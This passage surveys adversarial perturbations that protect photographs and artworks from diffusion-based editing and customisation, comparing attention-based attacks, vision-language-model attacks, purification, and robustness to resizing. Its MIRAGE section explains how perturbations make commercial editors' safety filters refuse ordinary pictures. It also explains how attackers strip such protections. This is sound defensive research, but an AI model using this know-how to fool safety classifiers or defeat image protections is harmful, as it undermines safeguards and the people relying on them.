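The attack did better in a later comparison by Abdel Magid and colleagues, lowering the share of successful edits from 81.4% to about 49%. Their judge also counted edits with major visual defects as failures, which may explain the difference.

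### Lowering attention to the reference

Shen and colleagues then removed the attention from output tokens to reference tokens by hand during an edit, and the resulting picture depended only on the text. Their method, DeContext, searches for a perturbation with the same effect. The attack maximises 1 − r within the budget, where r is the reference share averaged over output tokens, attention heads and selected blocks.

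The optimization runs for 800 iterations. Each one draws one of 60 instructions, fresh noise and a timestep from the noisiest 2% of the schedule, where the reference had the most measured influence. The edited image is still almost entirely noise at that stage, so pure noise can be used in its place. The loss covers the first 26 single-stream blocks, which reduced identity similarity to 0.13, compared with 0.52 when it covered all the double-stream blocks.

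On the CelebA-HQ portraits, Shen and colleagues reduced identity similarity from 0.79 to 0.12, and software still found a face in nearly every picture. Someone who asked for a photo of the woman in the park would get a natural-looking photo of someone else. But the perturbation made little difference when the researchers asked the editor to move a person to a mountain, change the pose and add a backpack. They explain that the model already gives the reference little attention in such edits, so reducing it further changes little.

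In *VETO*, Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness on FLUX.2, Kontext's successor. With a budget of 32/255, DeContext cut the success rate of edits within the original scene from 78.7% to 20.7%. For edits that moved the subject to a new scene, the rate fell only from 83.3% to 42.0%.

Abdel Magid and colleagues point out that lowering the reference share also frees attention for the text, which helps the model follow the instruction. The size of the subject matters too. The person filled 92% of the reference tokens in a close-up portrait they examined, but only 31% in a full-body photograph, where the face covered 49 of the 1,024 tokens. If the background receives 0.28 of the attention and the face 0.02, a perturbation that removes only the background's part lowers the reference share from 0.30 to 0.02 without affecting the face.

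Information can also reach the output indirectly. Ge, Gandikota and colleagues blocked individual attention paths in FLUX.2 and checked what the output lost (*Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, 2026).

| Blocked path | Colour lost | Style lost | Person's identity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference to output | 13.4% | 16.4% | 76.7% |
| Reference to text | 86.2% | 97.3% | 45.6% |

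Colour and style mostly reach the output through the text tokens, while identity mostly reaches it directly. When Ge and colleagues copied the text tokens from one edit into another, the reference's colour transferred in 92% of cases and the person's identity in 0.7%. The padding tokens alone transferred the colour in 85% of cases.

Abdel Magid and colleagues cite this work as a reason not to suppress attention. That reason is weaker for faces than for paintings, because DeContext mainly blocks the direct path, which matters most for a face. To hide a style, a painter would also have to block the path through the text.

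### Raising attention until the model copies

Abdel Magid and colleagues manually set the reference share in Kontext to zero and to one. At zero in the early double-stream blocks, the editor still produced pictures that followed the instruction. At one, it increasingly reproduced the source photograph as they extended the change to more blocks. When the source was a plain black image, the output turned black too.

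Their method, Copying-as-Defense, looks for a perturbation that raises the share:

minimise over δ the average over output tokens, heads and blocks of (1 − m)², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where m is one output token's reference share. Squaring penalises uneven attention. If two tokens have shares of 0.9 and 0.9, the average penalty is 0.01, but with 1.0 and 0.8 it is 0.02, although the mean share is the same. A few tokens with low shares therefore count for more than they would in a plain average.

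The attack uses an empty instruction, so the owner doesn't have to guess what someone will ask for. On Kontext it covers only the first ten blocks, so the computer can skip the rest of the network. Protecting a photograph takes about 11 minutes, compared with 16 for DeContext, even though the attack runs for 1,000 steps and DeContext runs for 800.

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested the method in October 2026 on Kontext and on FIBO Edit, which takes instructions as structured descriptions. They used 20 portraits and 30 synthetic full-body photographs, with 15 edits of each image and a budget of 12/255. A vision-language model counted an edit as successful if it carried out the instruction, kept the person's identity and unrelated content, and had no major defects. The table gives the share of successful edits, and its last row is the simple average of the other four.

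| Editor and photographs | No perturbation | PhotoGuard, encoder | Flow-matching error | DeContext | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kontext, portraits | 82.0% | 78.0% | 52.0% | 21.0% | 16.0% |
| Kontext, full-body | 81.6% | 81.8% | 44.2% | 24.9% | 5.1% |
| FIBO Edit, portraits | 80.0% | 82.3% | 52.7% | 59.7% | 18.3% |
| FIBO Edit, full-body | 81.8% | 81.3% | 47.6% | 66.4% | 56.4% |
| Average | 81.4% | 80.9% | 49.1% | 43.0% | 24.0% |

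Copying did best in three of the four settings. But on full-body photographs with FIBO Edit, more than half of the edits still succeeded, and raising the flow-matching error worked better. Some of the failed edits on FIBO Edit were not copies, and some had visible defects. Abdel Magid and colleagues did not test whether the protection survives compression, resizing or purification.

PhotoGuard's encoder attack had almost no effect in this study, but that result doesn't hold for every editor of this type. Grebe and colleagues found that the attack, with the same budget, cut FLUX.2's success rate from 78.7% to 18.0% for edits within a scene and from 83.3% to 6.0% for new scenes. The two studies used different editors, photographs and judges, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

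Abdel Magid and colleagues also tried lowering the reference share, to test whether the direction of the change mattered, with the same double-stream blocks, budget and number of steps. On Kontext's full-body photographs, 80.7% of edits then succeeded, compared with 5.1% when they raised it. This is strong evidence for raising attention rather than lowering it in those blocks, but not a fair test of lowering attention in general. DeContext lowers it in the single-stream blocks and reduced the success rate to 24.9% on the same photographs.

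VETO, the method that Grebe and colleagues propose, also raises attention to the reference but spreads it out. It maximises the entropy −Σ A ln A of the weights between output and reference tokens, in both directions. If an output token gives a total weight m to the reference, and H is the entropy of how that weight is divided among the reference tokens, the sum equals

mH − m ln m.

When the reference tokens receive a total attention weight of m = 0.3, their contribution to the attention entropy, −Σ a ln a, is 0.36 if one token gets all of that weight and 2.44 if it is spread evenly over 1,024 tokens. Raising m to 0.6 with an even spread gives 4.47. The output token then draws heavily on the photograph, but without focusing on the relevant part.

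With a perturbation budget of 4/255, VETO cut the success rate on FLUX.2 from 81.0% to 3.3% across 300 edits. When Grebe and colleagues replaced the entropy with a loss that lowers the reference share, the success rate was 5 percentage points higher on FLUX.2 and 19 percentage points higher on FIBO Edit.

### Blocking reconstruction and blocking edits

An editor's output can be compared with the original x or with the clean edit f(x, p), and an attack can move it away from one without moving it away from the other. Suppose a pixel value is 100 in the photograph and 160 in the clean edit, where snow covers the grass. If a perturbation makes the editor return 100, the output is 60 levels from the clean edit but reconstructs the original value exactly. If the editor returns 220, the output is again 60 levels from the clean edit, but it is also 120 levels from the original.

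Copying-as-Defense aims to protect a photograph by making the editor reproduce it without the requested edit. A test that counted only failed reconstructions would therefore score a perfect copy as no protection. In 2020, an attack by Ruiz and colleagues had similarly made GANimation return portraits almost unchanged. The copies from Kontext are less faithful and often fail to preserve the person's face. Identity similarity was 0.33 for portraits and 0.27 for full-body photographs, compared with 0.91 and 0.78 for edits of unprotected photographs.

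DeContext does the reverse, breaking the link to the photograph while letting the editor carry out the instruction. If someone asks for a violent scene, the editor may still draw one with a stranger in it. That protects the woman's identity but doesn't prevent the violent picture, and the stranger may still wear her clothes or stand in her garden. If the editor returns a copy of the photograph instead, the violent content never appears. A painter worried about imitation has different needs. The painter wants to prevent the editor from transferring the painting's style to a new picture, but isn't harmed if it returns the painting unchanged, because the copy reveals nothing that the downloaded file didn't already contain.

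### Editors that include a vision-language model

Some editors also pass the photograph through a vision-language model, a network that takes in pictures and text together. Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit both work this way:

1. The vision-language model processes the photograph with the user's instruction and a system prompt, the editor's fixed instructions to the model.
2. The editor converts the model's internal states into a condition for the denoiser, which represents what to change.
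3. A separate image encoder turns the photograph into latents that supply its appearance.
4. The denoiser generates the edit from noise, using both the condition and the latents.

An attack can therefore try to corrupt the instruction while leaving the photograph's appearance intact. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NullEdit*, do this by making the vision-language model's states resemble those for an instruction that requests no change. Let h(x, p) be the states for photograph x and instruction p, and let p₀ be the no-change instruction. NullEdit solves

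minimise sim(h(x + δ, p), h(x, p)) − λ · sim(h(x + δ, p), h(x, p₀)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where sim is the average cosine similarity between matching tokens. The method averages the gradient over eight instructions and runs for 1,000 steps with a budget of 16/255.

Both terms are necessary. Only moving the states away from the normal ones blocked the edit but ruined the picture, while only moving them towards the no-change ones let most edits through. Both sets of states come from the same photograph, so they are similar, and the gradients of the two similarities point in nearly the same direction. Suppose these gradients are (10, 1) and (10, −1), where the first number reflects the photograph's content and the second the instruction. Subtracting λ times the second gradient from the first leaves (0, 2) when λ = 1, which concerns only the instruction. With λ = 0.8 the result is (2, 1.8),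 and minimising the loss also pushes the states away from the photograph's content. With λ = 1.2 it is (−2, 2.2), which pulls them towards that content.

Huang and colleagues saw this pattern on Step1X-Edit. Software found no face in at least 93.5% of the outputs when λ was below 1. When λ was above 1, the outputs looked normal but many edits succeeded.

NullEdit was tested on photographs of 50 people from each of CelebA-HQ and VGGFace2, with 12 instructions per photograph. A separate model scored how well each output followed its instruction. For CelebA-HQ on Step1X-Edit, this score fell from 0.59 to −1.22, while identity similarity rose from 0.46 for ordinary edits to 0.55. The rise makes sense because an edit such as adding a beard alters the face, while a failed edit leaves it alone. On Qwen-Image-Edit, the score fell from 0.96 to −0.90, but structural similarity to the source also fell,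 from 0.73 to 0.58, so the photograph was less well preserved. NullEdit kept over 90% of its effect on the four instructions that were not used to compute the perturbation.

NullEdit is the clearest case of blocking an edit without blocking reconstruction. In *DiE-VL* (November 2026), Zhao, Zheng and colleagues attack the same path but accept a ruined picture. Their method uses only the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL and minimises the similarity between its states for the protected and original photographs, giving image tokens 40% of the weight and instruction tokens 60%. The loss covers layers 8, 16, 24 and 28, the last of which feeds the editor.

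DiE-VL is meant to make one protected file work on several editors, which use different system prompts and image sizes. Each of its 3,000 steps therefore draws one of 60 combinations of system prompt and instruction. It more often draws combinations for which the protected and original photographs still produce similar states. The steps also vary the image size, and later steps include compression.

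Zhao and colleagues tested 100 images, 60 of them from face datasets, with two new instructions for each. All methods had a perturbation budget of 16/255. A vision-language model scored the 200 edits from 0 to 10 on how well they followed the instruction and preserved what should stay the same.

| Method | Step1X-Edit | Qwen-Image-Edit |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 8.85 | 9.29 |
| AdvDM, adapted to the image encoder | 8.15 | 9.16 |
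| DeContext | 6.94 | 8.49 |
| NullEdit | 5.70 | 8.42 |
| DiE-VL | 1.10 | 2.39 |

Both editors were given the same protected images. Zhao and colleagues computed the perturbations for the four older methods in the study, including the three in the table, on parts of Step1X-Edit, so the Qwen-Image-Edit column measures how well those perturbations transfer. NullEdit worked much better on Qwen-Image-Edit when Huang and colleagues computed the perturbation for that editor. Zhao and colleagues also ran DeContext for only 200 steps, a quarter of its original number.

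DiE-VL had an advantage too, because both editors contain Qwen2.5-VL, the model it attacks. Kontext has no vision-language model to attack. The results show that a perturbation can transfer between editors that share Qwen2.5-VL, but they don't show whether it would work on an editor with a different vision-language model.

Attacking the final layer alone was much less effective. In a separate test on 50 images, adding layer 16 to the attack lowered the score from 5.37 to 2.23 on Step1X-Edit and from 6.07 to 3.40 on Qwen-Image-Edit.

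DiE-VL also damaged faces more on Step1X-Edit than on Qwen-Image-Edit. When Step1X-Edit edited face photographs perturbed by DiE-VL, software found no face in 89% of the outputs, compared with 23% for clean photographs. On Qwen-Image-Edit the figures were 29% and 18%. DiE-VL usually destroyed the face on Step1X-Edit without attacking the image encoder that supplies the photograph's appearance, so the vision-language model must influence more than the requested change. This helps explain why NullEdit has to balance its two terms so closely.

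JPEG compression weakened DiE-VL much more on Qwen-Image-Edit than on Step1X-Edit. On a subset of 50 edits, compression at quality 80 raised its score from 2.00 to 6.52 on Qwen-Image-Edit, but only from 1.30 to 2.10 on Step1X-Edit.

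## What compression, purification and a change of model do to the perturbation

The owner of a photograph has to fix the perturbation before whoever downloads the file chooses how to process it and which model to use. If P stands for the processing and f for the editor or customised model, the owner's problem is

maximise over δ the smallest damage to f(P(x + δ)), over every P and f that someone might choose, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

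The attacks described so far mostly solve an easier version, in which P leaves the file alone and f is the surrogate model.

With classifiers, the person computing the perturbation usually moves second instead, and in both cases moving second is an advantage. Suppose an image's owner can choose between a perturbation that survives compression but not blurring and one that survives blurring but not compression. The owner has to choose first, so the downloader can always pick the method that removes the perturbation. If the downloader had to choose first, the owner could always pick the perturbation that survives.

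Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* that artists will always be at a disadvantage, because they must release a protected image before others try to defeat the protection. A perturbation might still survive all the processing that people can practically apply, but a fair test has to let attackers adapt to it. Researchers who study classifiers learned to judge a defence by adaptive attacks, which they design with knowledge of that defence, because many defences withstood older attacks and then fell to new ones, as happened early on with defensive distillation. Hönig and colleagues want image-protection tools tested the same way, by people who actively try to get around them.

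### Purification and DiffPure

Like SDEdit, purification with a diffusion model adds noise to an image and then denoises it. The noising step multiplies the perturbation by √ᾱ_t and adds noise with standard deviation √(1−ᾱ_t), so the perturbation's size relative to the noise is proportional to √(ᾱ_t/(1−ᾱ_t)). This factor is 3 when ᾱ_t is 0.9, 1 when it is 0.5, and one third when it is 0.1.

The picture's own detail shrinks by the same factor, so noise that hides the perturbation also hides hair and brushstrokes. The denoiser can replace the hair because it has learned what hair usually looks like, and the large shapes that survive the noise show where it belongs. Nothing in its training would lead it to restore the perturbation. The result looks like the original photograph, but the denoiser has generated some of the fine detail.

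Weili Nie and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 under the name DiffPure, to clean images before a classifier labelled them. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, they reported a robust accuracy of about 70%. Their defence was hard to test because the noise differs on every run, so a perturbation that works once may fail the next time. An adaptive attacker can deal with this through expectation over transformations, which maximises the average loss over the random processing τ:

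maximise over δ the average over τ of L(f(τ(x + δ)), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The attacker runs the purifier several times at each step and averages the gradients. When Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim re-tested DiffPure this way in 2023, its robust accuracy fell to about 50%. That is still far above an undefended classifier's, but much of the robustness claimed earlier was due to testing with weak attacks.

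This weakness helps the owner of a protected photograph much less, because the owner would have to compute the perturbation against the purifier that somebody will use later. *BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) points out that purification, often inadequate as a defence for classifiers, became a strong attack on protected images because the owner can no longer adapt the perturbation.

The choice of purifier matters a good deal. Xue and Chen used pixel-space diffusion models, whose denoisers had resisted their attacks. For pictures with an AdvDM perturbation of 16/255, later edits had an FID of 297, compared with 166 for unprotected pictures. Purification with a pixel-space model lowered it to 161. A latent diffusion model left it at 300, probably because that model's encoder amplifies the perturbation before any noise is added. JPEG compression left it at 296. The pixel-space result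 shows that the disruption had gone, but not that every purified picture kept its own details.

### A test with human judges

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, each at its strongest settings, on 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. For each protection tool, they customised Stable Diffusion 2.1 in the ordinary way and with four methods meant to overcome the protection. Three of these methods only processed the pictures before customisation, using general-purpose tools.

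They then generated pictures for ten prompts and recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each judge saw two pictures for the same prompt, one from a model trained on protected art and one from a model trained on the unprotected originals. Five people compared each pair for quality, and five for how well it captured the artist's style. For each artist and question, the success rate was

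(votes for the picture from protected art) / (10 prompts × 5 annotators).

A rate of 50% means the judges could not tell which model had trained on protected art, and a rate near 0% means the protection worked. The best single method had a median success rate above 40% against each of the three tools. It only processed the pictures, so it would also work with a company's customisation service whose model the user can't inspect.

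These medians are a little below 50%, so the protection still had a slight effect for the typical artist. Results for single artists are less certain, because with 50 independent votes, chance alone would typically move a rate by about 7 percentage points. Protection also varied a lot between artists, and the methods worked worst for artists whose style the model imitated badly even from unprotected pictures.

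Hönig and colleagues also report that choosing the best of the four methods for each picture beat training on unprotected art. That comparison is less convincing, because they chose the best method using the judges' own votes. If each method were only as good as training on unprotected art and won half its comparisons at random, at least one of the four would still win about 94% of the time.

Glaze often failed even when nobody tried to get around it. With ordinary customisation, the judges preferred 30% of the pictures from Glaze-protected art. Hönig and colleagues calculate that Glaze's original results imply 10% at most. After talking to the Glaze team, they traced the difference to small changes in the training script, such as the software library and settings, which artists can't control.

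### The dispute over automated measures

IMPRESS, an earlier purification method, had already been presented as defeating Glaze. According to Hönig and colleagues, the Glaze team argued in a 2023 reply that the evidence for IMPRESS relied on automated scores instead of human judgement, and that purification had little effect on work by artists who were not already well represented in the model's training data.

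Hönig and colleagues answer both objections. They used only human judgements, and the best method succeeded about as often for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%). The two teams agree that automated scores, such as CLIP similarity, are unreliable for judging artistic style.

The two teams disagree about who should judge the imitations. The Glaze team surveyed artists and warned that crowdworkers may have little artistic expertise. Hönig and colleagues reply that people who buy art are often not artists either, so an imitation that satisfies them can still take work away from a painter. Hönig and colleagues had wanted to recruit artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study of the tools' weaknesses. A few said that the imitations of their own style had succeeded.

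Glaze and Mist both released a version 2.0 after the study, but Hönig and colleagues found that these versions protected no better against their methods than the earlier ones. The Glaze team, who had seen the results before publication, then released version 2.1, which protects against the specific methods in the study. Artists can apply it to new work, but copies of older pictures will keep the older protection.

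### Making the perturbation harder to remove

An owner can also use expectation over transformations, which averages the protection objective over random compression, cropping and resizing. This works best when the transformations are realistic. It can still leave the image poorly protected under some of them, because it optimizes the average. Suppose one perturbation causes damage of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 at three image sizes, and another causes 0.35 at all three. The first has the higher average, 0.37, but gives little protection against someone who works at the third size.

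Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, studied this problem for phone and camera photographs, which often have 10 to 30 million pixels. Image editors shrink these photographs to between 0.25 and about 4 million pixels before encoding them. Dividing each side by s removes the finest detail and keeps only 1/s² of the spatial frequencies. If a perturbation's energy is spread evenly over all frequencies, as it roughly is when projected gradient descent runs at full resolution, dividing each side by four removes fifteen sixteenths of that energy.

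Their method, SRIM, optimises for the weakest size instead of the average:

maximise over δ the minimum over s of ‖E(R_s(x + δ)) − E(R_s(x))‖ / ‖E(R_s(x))‖, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where R_s shrinks each side by a factor of s. Testing every size at every step would be slow, so SRIM keeps a running estimate of the damage at about six sizes and usually works on the one where it is lowest.

Guo and colleagues also derived a limit for any perturbation, assuming that the encoder responds linearly. The squared shift at the size where the perturbation is weakest is at most C/ln S times the best possible for a known size, where S is the largest reduction divided by the smallest and C depends on the encoder. For the editors they considered, S is about 4. Doubling it to 8 would lower the limit by only a third, so the limit falls slowly as the range of sizes widens.

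Guo and colleagues tested SRIM on 160 photographs with a budget of 4/255. On a small version of the FLUX.2 editor, the LPIPS distance between edits of protected and clean photographs was 0.463 at the weakest size, compared with 0.192 for the best published method, Mist with expectation over transformations. With ordinary averaging, SRIM's loss still produced a distance of 0.382, so most of the improvement came from the loss. SRIM's perturbations were more visible than Mist's at the same budget, but its advantage remained at equal visibility.

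Kim and colleagues shape the perturbation's frequencies for another reason. In natural photographs, power falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so there is little of it in the finest detail. Typical perturbations add a lot there. People may not notice this, but purification methods can exploit it. BlurGuard therefore penalises

max over b of |ln(S_b(x + δ) / S_b(x))|,

where S_b is the average power in frequency band b. If a perturbation adds 10 units of power to a band that already had 100, the penalty is about 0.1. If it adds the same amount to a band that had 1, the penalty is about 2.4. BlurGuard divides the picture into regions, such as face, clothes and sky, and blurs the perturbation by a different amount in each. It then optimises the blurred perturbation with PhotoGuard's encoder loss.

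Kim and colleagues applied seven purification methods to 80 protected photographs and counted only the most successful one for each photograph. The table gives the FID of SDEdit edits, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 for every protection method.

| Method | Share kept | After purification | Before purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlurGuard | 92.9% | 107.9 | 116.2 |
| Score distillation | 48.4% | 91.5 | 189.0 |
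| PhotoGuard | 45.6% | 92.2 | 202.0 |
| Mist | 38.9% | 91.0 | 233.7 |
| AdvDM | 38.5% | 98.3 | 255.6 |

BlurGuard kept 92.9% of its effect partly because that effect was much smaller to begin with. After purification, its FID was only about 10% higher than AdvDM's. The benefit was clearer in other tests. Adding BlurGuard's blurring to Mist raised the FID after purification from 91.0 to 137.9, and for inpainting BlurGuard reached an FID of 162.9, compared with 133.8 for the best competing method.

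An owner can also attack the purifier directly. AntiPure, the method in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, does this to protect images against customisation. After purification, similarity to the real person was 0.55 with AntiPure and 0.61 with PhotoGuard, and software still found a face in 95% of AntiPure's pictures. The improvement is small and may not carry over to other purifiers.

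### Three evaluations from 2026

Three recent evaluations seem to disagree about how long protection lasts, but they tested different things. *PREEMPT* (Tang and Bharati, 2026) found that routine processing weakens protection only slightly. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found that protection mostly disappears once a different kind of model has processed the picture. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) found that it rarely prevents one especially harmful use.

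| Evaluation | Pictures | What happens after publication | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Bharati | Faces, artworks and objects | Routine processing, edits, or both in sequence | Similarity to the original |
| Zhao and colleagues | Portraits, objects and animals | Purification, then inpainting | Distance from the clean edit |
| Qiwei and colleagues | Synthetic full-body pictures of adults | Inpainting of various regions | Nudity, likeness and naturalness |

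#### Routine processing

Tang and Bharati applied JPEG compression, blurring, cropping, flipping and brightness changes to pictures protected by four methods, with a perturbation budget of 12/255. Protected pictures already differed slightly from the originals, with a similarity of 0.87 to 0.91, and compression changed this by only about 0.01. But the test only compares the processed picture with the original, so it shows that the protected picture still looks a little different but not whether a later edit would fail.

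Tang and Bharati's mixed sequences, which combine processing with edits, are better evidence. Editing also makes an unprotected picture drift from the original, so they put clean pictures through the same sequences. The protected pictures drifted further, which means some protection survived. They ran the tests on InstructPix2Pix and Stable Diffusion 2.1, both much older than the editors people now use.

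Their summary score is harder to interpret. It is the similarity after editing divided by the similarity before, and a lower score counts as lost protection. For a perturbation, though, low similarity after an edit can mean that the protection worked. AdvDM had the lowest similarity after a single edit, 0.27 compared with 0.73 for clean pictures, yet by this score it lost the most protection. The gap in similarity between protected and clean pictures after editing is the better measure.

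The size of the budget explains some of the other disagreements about compression, because smaller perturbations are harder to see but easier to compress away. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, JPEG compression raised the PSNR of edits to pictures protected by DiffusionGuard from 15.2 to 18.4 decibels at a budget of 16/255, and from 16.4 to 20.3 at 8/255. The 8/255 result is much closer to the 22.2 decibels that compression alone gives for clean pictures. Compression cut the effect of SRIM, which has a budget of only 4/255, by more than half, from 0.398 to 0.150 on a subset of 40 photographs.

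#### A different model

If a perturbation fails to disrupt a second generative model, that model can return a clean copy of the image. Anyone can then edit the copy as often as they like, even with the model the owner had protected against, which Zhao and colleagues describe as "purify once, edit freely". A second classifier that the perturbation fails to fool labels the image correctly but leaves it unchanged.

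Six protections were computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the protected pictures were then purified with a diffusion transformer, an architecture that none of the six had targeted. The table gives the PSNR between edits of protected and clean pictures over 2,100 editing tasks. A higher PSNR means that less protection was left.

| Protection | No processing | JPEG | Purification by the transformer |
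|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 15.7 | 16.3 | 18.5 |
| AdvPaint | 13.8 | 16.9 | 19.4 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.2 | 18.4 | 19.3 |
| Mist | 14.6 | 16.3 | 17.9 |
| PhotoGuard | 14.7 | 16.4 | 17.5 |
| Score distillation | 16.0 | 17.0 | 19.1 |
| None (clean picture) | – | 22.2 | 19.6 |

The last row matters because purification changes clean pictures too. After purification, a picture protected by AdvPaint, which disrupts attention inside inpainting models, scored 19.4 decibels, almost the same as a purified clean picture, so hardly any protection was left. Mist and PhotoGuard kept some protection. Compression removed less of it, since every protected picture stayed well below the 22.2 decibels of a compressed clean one.

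Changing the model without purification gave mixed results. Measured by PSNR, all six protections disrupted edits on Stable Diffusion 2.0 about as much as on version 1.5. Choi and colleagues had reported that DiffusionGuard transferred to version 2.0 but PhotoGuard did not. Both findings could be right, because PSNR measures any difference from the clean edit, whereas Choi and colleagues judged from example pictures whether the edit followed its prompt.

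Zhao and colleagues also tried five newer editors, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, and report that all of them edited the protected pictures normally. They show example pictures but give no success rates. Whether a perturbation also works on another editor seems to depend on which parts the two editors share. SRIM's perturbations worked on three FLUX.2 editors of very different sizes that use the same image encoder, and DiE-VL's worked on two editors that use the same vision-language model.

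#### Full-body pictures

Earlier tests of inpainting mostly kept a person's face and changed the background. Qiwei and colleagues tested whether protection stops an editor from turning pictures of clothed people into nude ones, a common form of abuse. They used pictures of 648 synthetic adults rather than real people. They scored each output from 0 to 1, with higher scores for less nudity.

Only AdvPaint protected well, scoring 0.951, and only when the edited region exactly matched the one the owner had assumed. A small mismatch lowered the score to 0.739, and larger ones lowered it to 0.457 and then 0.283. When the owner had assumed a different kind of region, all four methods scored about 0.40 or less, except for some settings of one method that left visible noise. Owners can't know which region someone will edit, so the 0.951 is a poor guide to how well AdvPaint would protect images in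 actual use.

In the same experiments, the protections did better at changing the person's face. When the region matched, PhotoGuard, DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint reduced facial similarity from 0.60 to about 0.1, so all three would have passed a test of identity alone. Qiwei and colleagues consider this insufficient if the picture is still sexual, and clothes or surroundings could also identify the victim. PSNR was almost unrelated to nudity, with a correlation of −0.16, so a protection can do well in most earlier evaluations and still fail at this task.

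### Making commercial editors refuse

*MIRAGE* avoids the problem of transfer between generative models by returning to a targeted attack on a classifier, in this case the safety filter that commercial editors run on each uploaded picture. The editors refuse pictures that seem to break their rules. MIRAGE's perturbation makes an ordinary photograph look like prohibited content to such filters, so the editor refuses it whatever the instruction is, and the generative model never runs.

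The companies don't publish their filters, so MIRAGE computes the perturbation on a group of public image models. Filters at different companies all detect similar content, which probably helps a perturbation transfer more easily between them than between generative models. In June 2026, with a budget of 16/255, MIRAGE stopped OpenAI's GPT-Image, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok from editing more than 88% of protected pictures. PhotoGuard, BlurGuard and another earlier method barely worked on these editors.

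MIRAGE held up well under ordinary processing, such as compression, resizing and screenshots. The most damaging change was a crop like those in social media previews, and GPT-Image still refused 72% of the cropped pictures. MIRAGE was much weaker against people who knew how it worked and could run other models first. They cut the refusal rate to 12.5% on Gemini and Grok. Anyone who edits the picture with a model on their own computer can avoid the filter entirely.

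The protection also depends on filters that the companies can change without notice. Results on Grok varied considerably between early and mid-June. If a company made its filter more accurate, photographs already published could lose their protection. While the protection works, it also blocks harmless edits, including the owner's.

### Building protection into the model

Salman and colleagues proposed that a model's developer could also help by training the model to fail on protected pictures. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, 2026) describes two recent methods. GuardDoor retrains the autoencoder so that protected pictures come out as a fixed pattern, and APDM changes a model to prevent anyone from customising it on particular people.

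Kang and colleagues propose four requirements for such a model. It should block misuse of protected pictures, work normally on other pictures, and support the protection tools people already use. It should also keep its protection when someone modifies its weights. The last requirement is the hardest for models that anyone can download, because the person misusing the picture also controls the model.

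Kang and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with Mist at a budget of only 2/255. They first trained the autoencoder to turn protected pictures into high-contrast patterns. A simulated attacker then retrained the encoder to reconstruct those pictures correctly. To resist this, they trained a second model against simulated attacks, including long ones. The table gives the LPIPS distance between edits of protected and clean pictures, where higher means stronger protection. The last column compares reconstructions of clean pictures with the original autoencoder's reconstructions of them.

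| Model | Before the attack | After the attack | Clean reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.225 | – | – |
| Trained to protect | 0.751 | 0.118 | 30.9 dB |
| Also trained against long attacks | 0.743 | 0.622 | 25.7 dB |

At such a small budget, Mist alone had little effect, and the cooperating model more than tripled that effect. With the extra training, most of the protection survived 20 passes of the attack through its training data, whereas one pass removed the protection without it. But the extra training also made clean pictures worse for every user of the model. Their typical difference from the original autoencoder's output rose from about 7 levels out of 255 to 13.

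The result is preliminary. A second run kept 0.495 instead of 0.622. The attack changed only the encoder and was not designed to exploit weaknesses in the new training. Kang and colleagues describe the benefit as a delay on a single consumer graphics card, not as security.

This approach lets the owner's side respond after pictures are online, since a developer can train a new model to recognise the perturbations already in them. But it works only if people can't get the same model without the protection. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and many other unprotected models are already public, and anyone with a copy can keep using it.
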